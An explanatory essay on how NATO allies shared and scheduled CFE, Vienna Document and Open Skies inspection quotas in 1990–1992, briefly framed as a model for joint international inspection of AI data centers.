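# How NATO allies shared arms control inspection quotas, and what this suggests for joint inspection of AI data centers

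## Why NATO allies had inspection quotas to share

In the early 1990s, three agreements gave NATO members the right to inspect military forces across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, first on the ground and later also from the air. Each agreement capped the number of visits a country had to accept, so the sixteen allies had to share a limited number of inspections. From May 1990 they coordinated these inspections through the Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC) in Brussels. A coalition of states that wanted to inspect AI data centers would face a similar problem, since several governments would want to inspect and the host would accept only a limited number of visits. Most of the VCC's own papers remain unpublished, but the texts that created the quotas are public and explain much of why the allies needed a committee.

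### The three agreements

The most demanding of the three was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which the sixteen NATO members and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. Its members began to apply it provisionally on 17 July 1992, when its inspection periods started to run, and it entered into force on 9 November 1992. It limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and each member had to declare what it held and where. The *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), a binding annex to the treaty, set out how other members could check those declarations.

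The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures that binds its members politically but not legally. The states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the first version on 17 November 1990, two days before the CFE Treaty was signed. Members exchange data on their forces, announce large exercises and accept visits, but the document does not limit their weapons. Its inspections are based on those in the Stockholm Document of 1986, under which a state had to accept at most three inspections a year. According to *New National Verification Agencies*, a chapter in an official history of the CFE inspections, the workload under that agreement was too small for any European state to set up a full-time verification center.

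The Open Skies Treaty, which was signed in March 1992 and took effect in 2002, allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory with cameras and other sensors of limited resolution. The *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) limits ordinary cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimeters.

### What the CFE Treaty counted

A passive quota is the number of inspections a state must accept in a set period, and an active quota is the number it may carry out. The CFE and Open Skies treaties both use these terms. Under both, the passive quota is the harder limit, because a state cannot use the rest of its active quota once the other side has accepted all the inspections it owes.

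Under the CFE Treaty, a state's passive quota depended on how many "objects of verification" it had. Most were military units about the size of a brigade, regiment or air wing that held equipment limited by the treaty. Independent battalions and battalions located away from their parent brigade also counted, as did storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields where treaty-limited equipment was routinely present. One garrison could hold several objects, and each object that a team inspected used up one inspection.

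A state had some influence over its number of inspectable objects. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary written before the treaty took effect, a state could treat battalions within 15 kilometers of each other or of their brigade headquarters as part of the brigade, which left fewer objects to inspect. Naval infantry units did not count as objects, although their tanks and guns still counted towards the treaty's limits.

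The passive quota was a percentage of these objects. The *Protocol on Inspection* set it at 20 percent for the first 120 days, the baseline period, when members most needed to test whether the declared data were true. It then fell to 10 percent a year for three years while states destroyed or converted their surplus equipment. Inspectors could also watch most of that destruction without using any quota, and the host could not refuse them, which partly made up for the lower rate. The quota returned to 20 percent for a second 120-day period, to check whether the reductions had happened, and was then 15 percent a year for as long as the treaty lasted.

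For a state with 100 objects, all on its own soil and with no foreign forces present, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Period | Share of objects | Inspections the state must accept | Challenge inspections within that number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline period (120 days) | 20% | 20 | 3 |
| Reduction period (three years) | 10% a year | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| Second check (120 days) | 20% | 20 | 3 |
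| Afterwards | 15% a year | 15 a year | 3 a year |

Such a state would have received at most 70 of these inspections in about its first 44 months. The table rounds fractions down. The Protocol has no rule on rounding, but the American commentary argued for rounding down because the number of inspections must "not exceed" the quota.

The last column covers challenge inspections, which took place in an area of up to 65 square kilometers outside any declared site. A host could refuse one if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no limited weapons, and a refused request did not use up quota. Accepted challenge inspections counted toward the same total as ordinary ones, so an ally that used a visit to search a forest left one fewer for another ally that wanted to count tanks at a barracks.

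A country's quota also counted its forces stationed abroad. The American commentary gives the example of a Soviet Union with 500 objects, 400 of them at home. Its baseline quota would be 100 inspections, but only 80 could take place on Soviet territory. The other 20 would have to be of Soviet units in other countries. Another rule worked in NATO's favor. If American units made up a quarter of the objects in Germany, no more than a quarter of the inspections there could be of American units. Without this rule, the Soviet Union could have used all its inspections in Germany on the United States Army.

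### Limits on timing and on any one inspector

Allies could not simply divide the total among themselves, because the Protocol also limited how many teams could inspect at the same time. Only one team could be at a given inspection site at a time. A country did not have to accept more than two teams on its territory at once, or two percent of the inspections due there in that period if that number was larger. The two percent figure was larger only when more than 100 inspections were due, so the American commentary expected the exception to matter for the Soviet Union and perhaps Germany. A separate provision allowed no more than two teams at a time in any one Soviet military district.

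These caps left plenty of room overall. A team could stay at a declared site for up to 48 hours, so with two teams inspecting at a time, a state could in principle receive about 120 inspections in 120 days, six times what the state with 100 objects owed. But if three allies independently planned inspections for the same day, the host could turn the third team away. A team counted toward the cap only while it was inspecting, not while it was traveling, but a team that inspected several sites on one trip counted again at each. The Protocol allowed a team 48 hours in the country for the first inspection and 36 for each one after it, up to ten days in all, so a team that stayed 156 hours had to carry out at least four inspections. Deconfliction means arranging visits so that allied teams do not compete for the same dates or exceed what the host must accept.

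The treaty also did not require any country to accept more than half of its passive quota in a calendar year from the same state. The American commentary described this mainly as a restraint on the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have concentrated on a single NATO member, but it applied equally to the allies. In the treaty's final phase, the example state had to accept 15 inspections a year. Any one ally could carry out at most seven of them, so using them all took at least three inspecting states.

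### Paragraph 24

The treaty left each alliance to decide how many inspections each of its members could carry out, known as the member's active quota. Paragraph 24 of the Protocol's second section made dividing inspections among members "the responsibility solely of each group of States Parties". The CFE members formed two such groups, which matched the original NATO and Warsaw Pact memberships. Each state then had to notify all the others of its active quota within 120 days of signature for the baseline period, within 60 days of entry into force for the first year of reductions, and by 15 January for later periods.

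The paragraph gave no formula for the total number of inspections that a group had to divide. According to the American commentary, the negotiators left this out on purpose because they could not agree on a method, and the United States in particular wanted to stay free to allocate inspections within NATO. The obvious method was to add up the inspections the other side had to accept, but even that sum was uncertain, because Paragraph 24 let states inspect members of their own group. Each state could inspect another member up to five times a year, and those visits counted against the inspected state's passive quota. A Polish inspection in Hungary, for example, would have left one fewer inspection for NATO. If each of the six eastern states had visited the other five up to five times, they could on paper have carried out 150 inspections a year among themselves, though other limits reduced that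 number. The treaty forbade members to use this right to evade verification, but NATO still could not know in advance how many inspections would be left.

NATO members declared active quotas that together exceeded the eastern group's passive quotas. They treated these declarations as the most each country hoped to do and expected the passive quotas to limit the actual number of inspections. The Soviet Union, by contrast, notified only 50 percent of the eastern group's active quota, although it had about 60 percent of the group's objects.

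Overbooking kept the allies' options open as a group, but it did not guarantee any one of them an inspection. Those that acted early would have used up inspections that others had counted on, and the treaty had no procedure for deciding who went first. It also had no explicit provision for transferring an active quota to an ally, although a state could amend the number it had notified. The allies therefore had to settle these questions among themselves, and they agreed on a division before the treaty took effect.

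The allies also differed widely in their capacity to carry out inspections. Germany's verification center grew from 65 officers and noncommissioned officers in the fall of 1990 to 400 two years later, according to *New National Verification Agencies*. France and Britain each had about 100 people. Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy kept small permanent staffs, typically of 20 to 30 officers, and borrowed trained personnel from their armed forces for missions. Because every ally had the same legal right to inspect, they could have split the inspections equally, but that would not have matched the size of their agencies or the number of inspections each government wanted.

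### Quotas without alliances

The Vienna Document has no counterpart to paragraph 24. It provides for inspections, which cover an area where a large exercise is under way or where another state suspects one, and evaluation visits, which check the data a state has declared about a particular unit. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) obliges each state to accept three inspections a year, but no more than one from the same state. Any other member may compete for those three places, including neutral states such as Switzerland and Austria.

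A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. It need not accept more than two in a month or more than one at a time. No single state may use more than a fifth of another's quota, except that when the quota is below five, each visiting state may make one visit. A country with 130 units must therefore accept three visits a year, each from a different state. A country with 600 units must accept ten, and one state may make two of them.

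No alliance has a reserved share of inspections, so early requests have an advantage. In a 2010 article, the OSCE described "the usual run on inspections at the beginning of the year" and noted that none were left for the months that followed. NATO members risked using scarce inspections on duplicate visits, or all going in January and leaving the summer exercises unobserved. They could share an inspection, however, because the rules allow inspectors of up to three nationalities in one team and count the visit as an inspection by the state that leads it.

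The OSCE states reissued the document in 2011 with changes to, among other things, the timing of verification and the accuracy of unit coordinates (OSCE, 2011). The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) still gives ceilings of three inspections and between one and fifteen evaluation visits a year.

Open Skies sets quotas through fixed numbers and an annual negotiation. The treaty's annex *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* assigns each member a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept. These range from two for Portugal to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine have twelve each. A member may not fly more missions in total than it must accept, so small countries with low passive quotas can send only a few.

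The Open Skies Treaty specifies which countries may fly over which others. Its first distribution covered at most 75 percent of each country's passive quota, the number of observation flights it must accept each year. For Russia and Belarus together, that meant at most 31 flights, of which the treaty's annex allocated 28. The United States received eight, Germany, France and Britain three each, and smaller allies one or two. Only one went to a country then outside NATO, Poland. In principle, any two members may make the same number of flights over each other, but the first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus and gave those two countries four over the United States.

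Members review the distribution of flights every year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the treaty's decision-making body in Vienna. If they cannot agree within three weeks on the flights for a state, its distribution from the previous year stands. A state may transfer its flights to another with the consent of the country being overflown, but no state may take more than half of another's passive quota, the number of flights that country must accept each year. Members may also form a group that redistributes flights internally. The annex treats Russia and Belarus as one unit and the three Benelux countries as another, but it does not treat NATO as a unit.

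From 2006, according to the Delegation of Germany's *Quota distribution* (2010), the bargaining moved to an open meeting held in Vienna for two days each year, where officials from capitals and verification agencies divided the next year's flights and began scheduling them. When too many states wanted to fly over the same country, they shared flights. For 2005, the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision No. 14/04/rev.1 To The Treaty On Open Skies* had already given Germany three flights over Russia and Belarus, one shared with France and another with Spain and Latvia. By 2010, the German delegation reported, sharing had let every member receive the observation quotas it had asked for. The supply of flights has since shrunk because the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page lists 32 remaining members.

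## How NATO came to coordinate inspections, 1989–1991

The United States was the first to propose a common NATO body for inspections. In December 1989, nine months into the CFE negotiations in Vienna, Secretary of State James Baker proposed a NATO Arms Control Verification Staff. Koulik and Kokoski (1991) described the proposal, using press reports from early 1990, in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. By their account, Baker accepted that verification was a national responsibility, and the staff would have coordinated the allies' inspections and helped individual governments monitor compliance.

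Several allies rejected the plan, mainly because they expected American views to dominate the new staff. The United States had more experience verifying arms control treaties than any other ally, and it was the only one with a full range of monitoring technology, including satellites. Its On-Site Inspection Agency, created to carry out the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, employed about 200 people full time.

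The suspicion predated Baker's proposal. A Stimson Center summary written after the NATO summit of May 1989 reported that some Western politicians and officials thought Washington had used its satellite monitoring for political purposes. The Center argued that the United States could not impose its verification standards on the Europeans, who would undergo most of any intrusive inspections. Baker's push for a larger political role for NATO may have added to the unease. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Ministers Agree to Boost Political Role* described it as part of an effort to keep the United States active in Europe.

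The allies also had enough influence to change American plans. Washington had wanted to station inspectors permanently at hundreds of arms factories in both alliances, and at checkpoints on the edge of the treaty area. Several allies objected, and the United States gave up the idea in January 1990.

When the allied foreign ministers met in Brussels on 14 and 15 December 1989, they repeated in NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1989) that "verification is a national responsibility" and promised only to consider how best to organize themselves for it.

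Meanwhile, the negotiators in Vienna were deciding who would carry out the inspections. One option was to put inspection teams under verification bodies run by NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Another was to have a multilateral agency coordinate inspections under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE. The negotiators chose a third arrangement, with no central inspectorate. Individual states carried out the inspections, but the quotas applied to one bloc's inspections of the other.

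The task was so large that the allies would have found it hard to manage without coordinating. In *Implementing a Conventional Forces Europe (CFE) Treaty*, Bach (1990) estimated that they would have perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 sites to check in the East. Bach, an American lieutenant colonel at the NATO Defense College in Rome, gave a range because no official would commit to one figure. He expected the allies to have only 90 to 120 days to check the first data, and warned that they would have no second chance once the reductions began.

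### The committee of May 1990

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, set up the Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC) in May 1990, the month before Bach dated his paper (15 June). NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* (2022) quotes the committee's founding task, which was to "oversee cooperation in inspection co-ordination and data management" and to look for further ways to cooperate.

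On paper, Baker's plan and the VCC both left verification to national governments. Baker had proposed a standing staff to coordinate the work, whereas the VCC was a committee with two representatives from each of the sixteen allied governments. It acted only by consensus, so any ally, however small, could block a decision.

The committee and its staff also had no power to decide whether a state had broken the treaty. Each government analyzed its own inspection results, chose whether to share them with its allies, and decided whether to take a complaint to the Joint Consultative Group, the forum that the treaty created for disputes. Koulik and Kokoski thought this structure fell far short of what several Western experts had wanted, a verification agency that would collect and analyze data, work with intelligence services and handle complaints.

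NATO (1993) called the VCC unique among its committees because it brought together representatives of foreign and defense ministries. Some delegates came from the offices that ran the inspections. The Dutch delegates, for example, came from the Arms Control Branch, whose staff of about 16 to 18 officers also scheduled Dutch inspections with the armed forces.

American influence continued after Baker's plan was rejected. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO's VCC*, an online copy of part of the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, credits General John Galvin, then the commander of US forces in Europe, with a key part in persuading NATO headquarters to create the committee. Galvin insisted that the alliance had a central role in coordination, training and scheduling. The American agency's history may be generous to an American general, but his aims were close to Baker's, and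 the allies accepted them once a committee of governments was in charge.

Gebhardt von Moltke, NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Political Affairs, became the committee's permanent chairman. By 1994 the committee usually met monthly, and the head of its small professional staff, the Verification and Implementation Coordination Section (VICS), chaired most sessions. The first head of VICS was Leo Verbruggen, a retired Dutch navy captain.

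Sources differ on whom the committee reported to. According to Koulik and Kokoski, it was part of a Verification and Information Systems Directorate, whose head, Verbruggen, answered directly to the Secretary General and the Council. NATO's own page describes it as reporting directly to the Council. Koulik and Kokoski were writing while the arrangement was still new, which may explain the difference.

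A separate body, the High Level Task Force, made arms control policy. The allies had created it in 1986, and during the CFE negotiations it screened and approved proposals before NATO members raised them in Vienna. The VCC dealt with implementing what the negotiators had agreed. NATO still described this division of labor in 2022.

In July 1994, Necil Nedimoglu, then head of VICS, told a group of United Nations experts that the committee divided the inspection quotas, coordinated visits to declared sites and kept a common treaty database. He said it also helped allies assess compliance data, supported training courses and exchanged information on verification.

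### What the allies gained by pooling inspections

Koulik and Kokoski used a simple probability model to show how much certainty a given number of inspections could provide. Suppose that a share p of declared sites holds more equipment than the treaty allows, and that inspectors choose sites at random. A single inspection picks a compliant site with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, n inspections all pick compliant sites with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violating site is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

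| Random inspections | 1% of sites in violation | 10% in violation | 20% in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one site in a hundred was in violation, an ally that made five inspections would have a 5 percent chance of finding a violation, and one that made forty would have a 33 percent chance. NATO as a whole could expect about 300 inspections in the baseline period, which would raise the chance to 95 percent. The eastern states declared 1,507 objects of verification in February 1991, so the 20 percent quota would have given NATO 301 inspections. If the allies had used all the challenge inspections available within that total, 256 would have been left for declared sites, enough for a 92 percent chance.

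Pooling matters much less when violations are common. If a tenth of the sites held too much equipment, 29 random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and a large ally could have made that many alone. Koulik and Kokoski also doubted that a state could hide a militarily important force at only 1 percent of its sites. To keep an extra 10 percent of its equipment there, it would have to hold about ten times the permitted amount at each site, and they expected other means of monitoring to reveal that. Pooling therefore helps most when violations are rare, which is the case that worried the two researchers least.

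The model also assumes that inspectors recognize a violation whenever they visit a site that has one, and that equipment stays where it is. In practice, units moved tanks and guns between sites. The two researchers accepted that these movements, and eastern states' inspections of one another, would lower the figures, but probably not by much. The results apply only to declared sites, so routine visits would miss a hidden depot, and finding one would depend on intelligence and a challenge inspection.

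The formula also treats each choice as independent, so two teams can pick the same site, as they could if allies did not coordinate at all. If 15 of 1,507 sites were in violation, inspectors making 300 visits would find at least one about 95 percent of the time if teams might repeat one another's visits, and about 96.5 percent of the time if every visit were to a different site. Avoiding duplicates therefore adds little if teams choose at random, but more if several allies prefer the same few sites.

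Sharing results makes a larger difference. An ally that makes five inspections and sees no one else's reports can judge compliance only from those five, even if the other allies have made 295 more. A state thinking about cheating faces all 300 inspections whether or not the allies share results, so using the full quota is enough to deter it. But all sixteen allies can be confident that the state has complied only if they tell one another what they found.

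### Random visits and visits based on intelligence

Governments could choose sites at random or use cued sampling, which means sending a team to a suspicious site identified by satellite images, intercepted signals or earlier inspections. France planned to use cued sampling because it had so few inspections. It intended to identify sites with satellites and other national means, fly over them once a treaty allowed it, and save its ground inspections for disputed sites.

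Inspections guided by intelligence can be far more efficient than random ones because a good lead makes finding a violation much more likely, but a bad lead wastes a scarce visit. Koulik and Kokoski recommended using both methods, since intelligence can mislead and random visits show where it has gone wrong. Challenge inspections would always need a lead, because the treaty area covered more than six million square kilometers.

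For random sampling, the allies need a common list of sites and an agreement on who visits which. Cued sampling works best if they also share the intelligence behind each visit, and most of that intelligence belonged to the United States. The Stimson Center had already noted that the alliance would have to find a way to share it. Most of the other allies had no direct way to check the treaty except on-site inspection.

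### Limits on sharing

By the end of 1990 the alliance had a committee and hoped to standardize how its members inspected, but many governments would not give it detailed inspection plans. Koulik and Kokoski, citing the trade newspaper *Defense News*, attributed this to security concerns. The report did not elaborate, but a list of planned visits could reveal which sites a government suspected and hint at how it knew about them. If the list leaked, the inspected state would also have time to prepare.

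Some members again wanted more emphasis on national control when the allies discussed using aircraft for verification. NATO owned a fleet of 18 radar planes, known as AWACS, with crews from eleven countries. A NATO official suggested fitting some of them with sensors to watch forces on the ground. The fleet's general manager said in December 1990 that the planes could be ready for verification missions in six to nine months. The allies had not agreed on a common position when Koulik and Kokoski finished their report in October 1991.

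Cooperation went further in practical matters. NATO scheduled a course for inspectors at its school in Oberammergau, Germany, for late February 1991, and by March a database covering all the allies was nearly complete. Between 29 January and 1 February, Canadian inspectors practiced at two Dutch sites, which they also flew over by helicopter, and concluded that the treaty's inspection rules were generally workable. In June nine Belgian inspectors ran a trial in Hungary, where their hosts let them drive some of the vehicles. The committee spent much of its first 18 months on the quotas and on a schedule, and later adopted a sign-up matrix for the schedule.

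Some eastern states wanted to share more than NATO did. Early in 1991 Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland pressed for all the treaty's members to see the results of every inspection. Western governments answered cautiously and said any cooperation would be ad hoc.

### The agreement not to inspect one another

The allies agreed not to use their treaty right to inspect one another, according to the American history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Canada's visit to the Netherlands was therefore training and used no quota.

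Under the agreement, the committee had to divide only the inspections of eastern states. But by giving up visits that would have used some of their passive quotas, NATO members left those quotas entirely open to the other side.

When Germany unified in October 1990, East Germany's military sites became German and fell under the agreement, but Soviet troops remained in the east. The allies decided that only Germany would inspect those troops. The agency's history gives no reason, although the decision kept other allies' inspectors off German soil, as the general agreement did.

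Together, unification and the agreement cut the number of inspections that the other fifteen allies could expect to make. The total fell further in November, when the Soviet Union declared about 900 objects of verification instead of the 1,500 its representatives had given as a working figure during the negotiations.

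## Dividing and scheduling the first 251 CFE inspections, 1990–1992

The allies had promised not to inspect one another, so they had only inspections of the eastern states to divide. There were 251 of these in the 120-day baseline period, and the United States received 45. Both numbers come from the American On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, available on the Federation of American Scientists website. It is the fullest public account of the bargaining, but it covers the American side best and doesn't give any other ally's final allocation. For the scheduling, the notes in that copy cite Nedimoglu's 1994 speech to the United Nations experts and an agency briefing paper from 13 November 1992, the last day of the baseline period.

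### The starting formula

The VCC began with the number of inspections each ally had to accept. It worked out an ally's passive quota as a percentage of the passive quotas of all sixteen allies, and applied that percentage to the total the eastern states had to accept:

ally's active quota = (ally's passive quota ÷ NATO's total passive quota) × eastern group's total passive quota

Under this rule, a country that opened more of its own bases earned more inspections. American forces in Europe accounted for 8 percent of NATO's passive quota, which would have given the United States about 20 of the 251 inspections.

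The starting figures for the other allies can be estimated from the object counts that Koulik and Kokoski published for February 1991. Every state had to accept inspections of 20 percent of its objects, so an ally's share depends only on how many objects it had.

| Ally | Objects of verification, February 1991 | Share of 251 inspections under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 470 | 62 |
| France | 236 | 31 |
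| United Kingdom | 225 | 30 |
| Italy | 190 | 25 |
| United States | 169 | 22 |
| Turkey | 150 | 20 |
| Spain | 94 | 12 |
| Netherlands | 88 | 12 |
| Denmark | 64 | 8 |
| Greece | 61 | 8 |
| Norway | 59 | 8 |
| Belgium | 50 | 7 |
| Portugal | 28 | 4 |
| Canada | 13 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0 |

The formula did not count American bases outside Europe, because the treaty covered only the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. The United States, the strongest military power in the alliance, therefore ranked fifth, behind Italy. Iceland had the same treaty right to inspect as Germany, but the formula gave it no inspections.

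The table gives the United States 22 inspections rather than 20 because 169 objects are 8.9 percent of NATO's 1,899. Elsewhere, the Federation of American Scientists history lists 2,447 NATO objects, which would make the American share 6.9 percent, or 17 inspections. On any of these counts, the formula would have given the United States at most half the inspections it eventually received.

### Why 251 and not 301

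Koulik and Kokoski counted 1,507 eastern objects, which implied 301 baseline inspections. The official history reports 251, which at the same ratio corresponds to about 1,255 objects. The history does not explain the difference.

The simplest explanation is that the number of objects fell. In the seventeen months between the 1991 count and the start of inspections, the Soviet Union broke up and its army continued to withdraw from Central Europe. A drop of one sixth would be enough to explain the difference.

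Inspections within the eastern group could also have used up part of the total, since they counted against the host's passive quota. About 50 such inspections would account for the gap, but the history does not report how many took place. The 251 may instead include only inspections of declared sites. Subtracting the 15 percent that the treaty allowed for challenge inspections from the 301 leaves 256, which is close to 251. However, the American total of 44 completed inspections appears to include a challenge inspection, which makes this explanation less likely. NATO may also have left out the Soviet units in eastern Germany that only German teams could inspect.

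The main reason is probably a fall in the number of objects, but confirming this would require the July 1992 count.

### The argument over the American share

American planners had expected to do much more of the work. They first assumed that their teams would carry out at least 20 percent of NATO's baseline inspections and perhaps as many as 50 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. That meant 60 to 150 inspections, which implies a NATO total of about 300. The estimate was too high because most of the other allies wanted to use their own right to inspect.

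In the VCC, the United States asked for more than its 8 percent, which led to a debate that the history describes as heated. The American delegates argued that the number of U.S. units in Europe was a poor measure of the country's contribution to NATO. They also cited its experience with inspections under earlier treaties, and the money and aircraft it had to carry out many inspections. But the United States was only one of sixteen members, and the European allies wanted their share so they could take part in the security of their own continent.

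The number of inspections Washington needed also depended on how closely it would coordinate with NATO allies and how far it would rely on their inspections. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (Strait and Sicherman, 2008) listed both among the key policy decisions in setting the number. The catalogue dates the paper to 2008, but the text was written before the treaty was final. Even if the allies shared every result, a larger share of the inspections would let the United States decide where more of the teams went, which mattered because it had the best satellites.

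The VCC settled on about 18 percent, or 45 inspections, more than twice what the formula gave. The other fifteen allies together kept 206 instead of the 231 they would have had under the formula, so on average each gave up about one inspection in nine.

The United States still ended up well below its early projections. Its 18 percent share would have been 54 inspections out of 300, but the smaller total reduced it to 45. That reduction explains more of the shortfall from the bottom of the original range than the bargaining does. Nearly all of the shortfall from the top came from the allies' refusal to let one country do half the inspections.

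### Inspections in exchange for seats

Part of the extra American share came from allies that did not want to inspect much themselves. Some governments had few objects of verification and only a handful of treaty experts, and they saw no reason to pay for their own inspection teams. They gave inspections to the United States on condition that their inspectors could join the American teams.

The allies hardly needed a treaty procedure for these transfers, because the VCC could assign more inspections to one ally and fewer to another.

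The smallest allies could not have supplied the whole US increase of about 25 inspections. By the estimates in the table, Iceland, Luxembourg, Canada, Portugal and Belgium together had only about 12 to give, and Canada sent a team of its own on the first day, so it did not give up all of its share. Either several middle-sized allies also gave up inspections, or the larger ones accepted fewer than the formula allotted them.

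The Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections* records that allied guest inspectors joined American teams on 22 inspections during the baseline period, half of the American total. Each of these teams usually included one or two guests. The first guest was Colonel Brenno Tesori of Italy, who went to Ukraine on 30 July 1992.

The guests came from the Netherlands, France, Germany, Denmark, Spain, Britain and Italy. Three of those countries had large verification agencies and could easily send their own teams, so the seats cannot all have been given in exchange for inspections the guests' countries gave up. Americans also traveled as guests on allied teams. Joining another country's team let a government see a site without using one of its own inspections, which was useful to large agencies as well as small ones.

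### Staff and travel

The American agency had to decide how many people to hire before it knew how many inspections it would carry out. By December 1990 its staffing plan had gone through more than 25 versions. It planned for 16 teams, then cut the number to eight after the Soviet Union declared far fewer objects than expected. Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who ran the agency's inspections in Europe, later told its historian that he accepted the cut with misgivings because it left him no reserve if anything went wrong.

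The European command ended up with 112 posts for the baseline period, enough for seven full inspection teams and part of another.

| Role | Posts |
|---|---|
| Team chiefs and deputies | 15 |
| Linguists | 18 |
| Weapons specialists | 14 |
| Planning, communications, logistics, transport, command and administration | 65 |

More than half of these people were support staff, not team leaders, linguists or weapons specialists. An ally with only a few inspections would still have needed some of the same support, which helps explain why a seat on an American team was attractive.

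Training added to the cost. German team leaders spent nine months learning Russian before their verification center opened, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Preparations*, and each team specialized in the forces of one country or group of countries.

The agency also needed enough capacity for an early peak in inspections. According to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*, its teams carried out 44 inspections in the four-month baseline period and only 51 in the next three years.

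For an ordinary inspection, the visiting state brought its team to a point of entry, usually a major airport, and the host took the team on from there. When the first American team went to Russia, a U.S. Air Force C-141 transport flew it from Frankfurt to Moscow. The Russians then provided an aircraft and vehicles for the trip to the site, about 250 miles away.

The costs are clearest in reduction inspections, where usually multinational teams watched states destroy surplus equipment. The VCC chose a lead nation for each inspection and rotated the role to spread the expense and trouble of arranging transport, lodging and meals.

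Many allies declined to lead inspection teams, mainly because of the cost, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*. U.S. policy was to accept whenever the VCC offered it the lead and to place at least one American on every team. In practice, during the baseline period, the United States led five of NATO's 23 reduction teams and joined 12 others, leaving six without an American.

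Eastern states at first added to the expense by destroying equipment in small batches over 30 days, so teams had to travel often. Colonel William Smith, who commanded the American agency's European operation, suggested smaller inspection teams. He also wanted states to process larger batches over the 90 days the treaty allowed, so that teams would travel less.

### The matrix

Once each ally had its quota of inspections, the VICS had to schedule them. Colonel John Reppert of the On-Site Inspection Agency proposed using a grid, and the VCC evaluated his method in December 1990. The rows were the six eastern countries, with a separate row for each Soviet military district that had sites to inspect, and the columns were successive three-day periods. The allies filled the grid in four steps.

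1. The VICS worked out how many inspections were available in each row.
2. Each ally signed up for a country or district and a three-day block, up to the number of inspections the VCC had given it.
3. The VICS compared the requests. Where too many allies wanted the same row in the same block, it negotiated until some of them moved to another date or another country.
4. Each ally chose for itself which unit or depot to inspect during its block.

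The treaty allowed no more than two inspection teams in a military district at a time. If Italy, Denmark and Turkey had all asked to inspect the same Soviet district in the first three days, the staff would have had to persuade one of them to wait or to go to another country, such as Romania. The staff could not order an ally to move, because the committee worked by consensus.

The fourth step made the scheme easier to accept because governments that wanted to keep their detailed plans from NATO had to disclose only a country and a date.

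However, the grid could not prevent two allies from choosing the same unit in different blocks. To avoid that, they would have had to compare plans privately.

The 120-day baseline period contained 40 blocks, so the 251 inspections averaged a little more than six per block. That was a modest load for the eastern group as a whole. By July 1992 the breakup of the Soviet Union had increased the group from six members to thirteen, and each could receive two teams at a time, for a total of 26 in any block.

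The Soviet Union had been the difficult part of the original plan. With 910 objects, it had to accept 182 inspections, or between four and five per block. The treaty's 2 percent rule would have let about three teams work there at once. If all of those objects had been on Soviet territory, three teams inspecting one site each per block could have made only 120 visits in 40 blocks, so some teams would have had to visit more than one site on a trip. The breakup eased the problem because Russia, Ukraine and Belarus each had to admit two teams at once.

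### Why the blocks lasted three days

A three-day block suited a trip to one site. The treaty allowed 48 hours for a first inspection, which left a day for the flight home and any delay. The 48 hours ended when the team returned to the point of entry, so a last night at a hotel in the capital did not count.

The first American inspection, at a tank depot in Buy, northeast of Moscow, shows how an inspection team spent its time. The times below are from the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Inspection* and are in Greenwich Mean Time.

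| Event | Date and time |
|---|---|
| Official arrival in Moscow | 18 July, 17:00 |
| Team names the site | 19 July, 00:00 |
| Team reaches Buy | 19 July, 08:55 |
| Both sides sign the inspection report | 20 July, 07:20 |
| Team flies out of Moscow | 21 July, 11:15 |

The visit took a little over 66 hours, six hours less than the block. The team lost the first seven hours because it had told Russia in its notice that it would name the site that long after landing. The journey to the site took almost all of the nine hours the treaty allowed the hosts, including a two-and-a-half-hour wait for ground transport.

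With the 36 hours allowed for a second inspection, a trip to two sites could last 84 hours, half a day longer than a block. A team that wanted to do both inspections in one block had to work faster than the treaty required. American teams carried out 44 inspections in 33 trips, so most trips covered a single site.

Eastern teams, by contrast, made only nine trips that included American sites during the baseline period, and inspected 23 of those sites. A Russian team that landed in Frankfurt on 13 August inspected one Canadian base and five American ones before it left on 22 August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Escort Mission*. The treaty limit for six inspections was 228 hours, or nine and a half days. One of the six was unplanned. The team found most of the tanks and armored vehicles missing from a barracks in Schweinfurt and used its right to follow them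 to the training area at Grafenwöhr, which would have been much harder for a team with three days.

Longer trips also saved airfares, which was apparently why the eastern states preferred them. NATO's short blocks cost more in travel but spread the inspections over more teams and let several allies into a country in quick succession.

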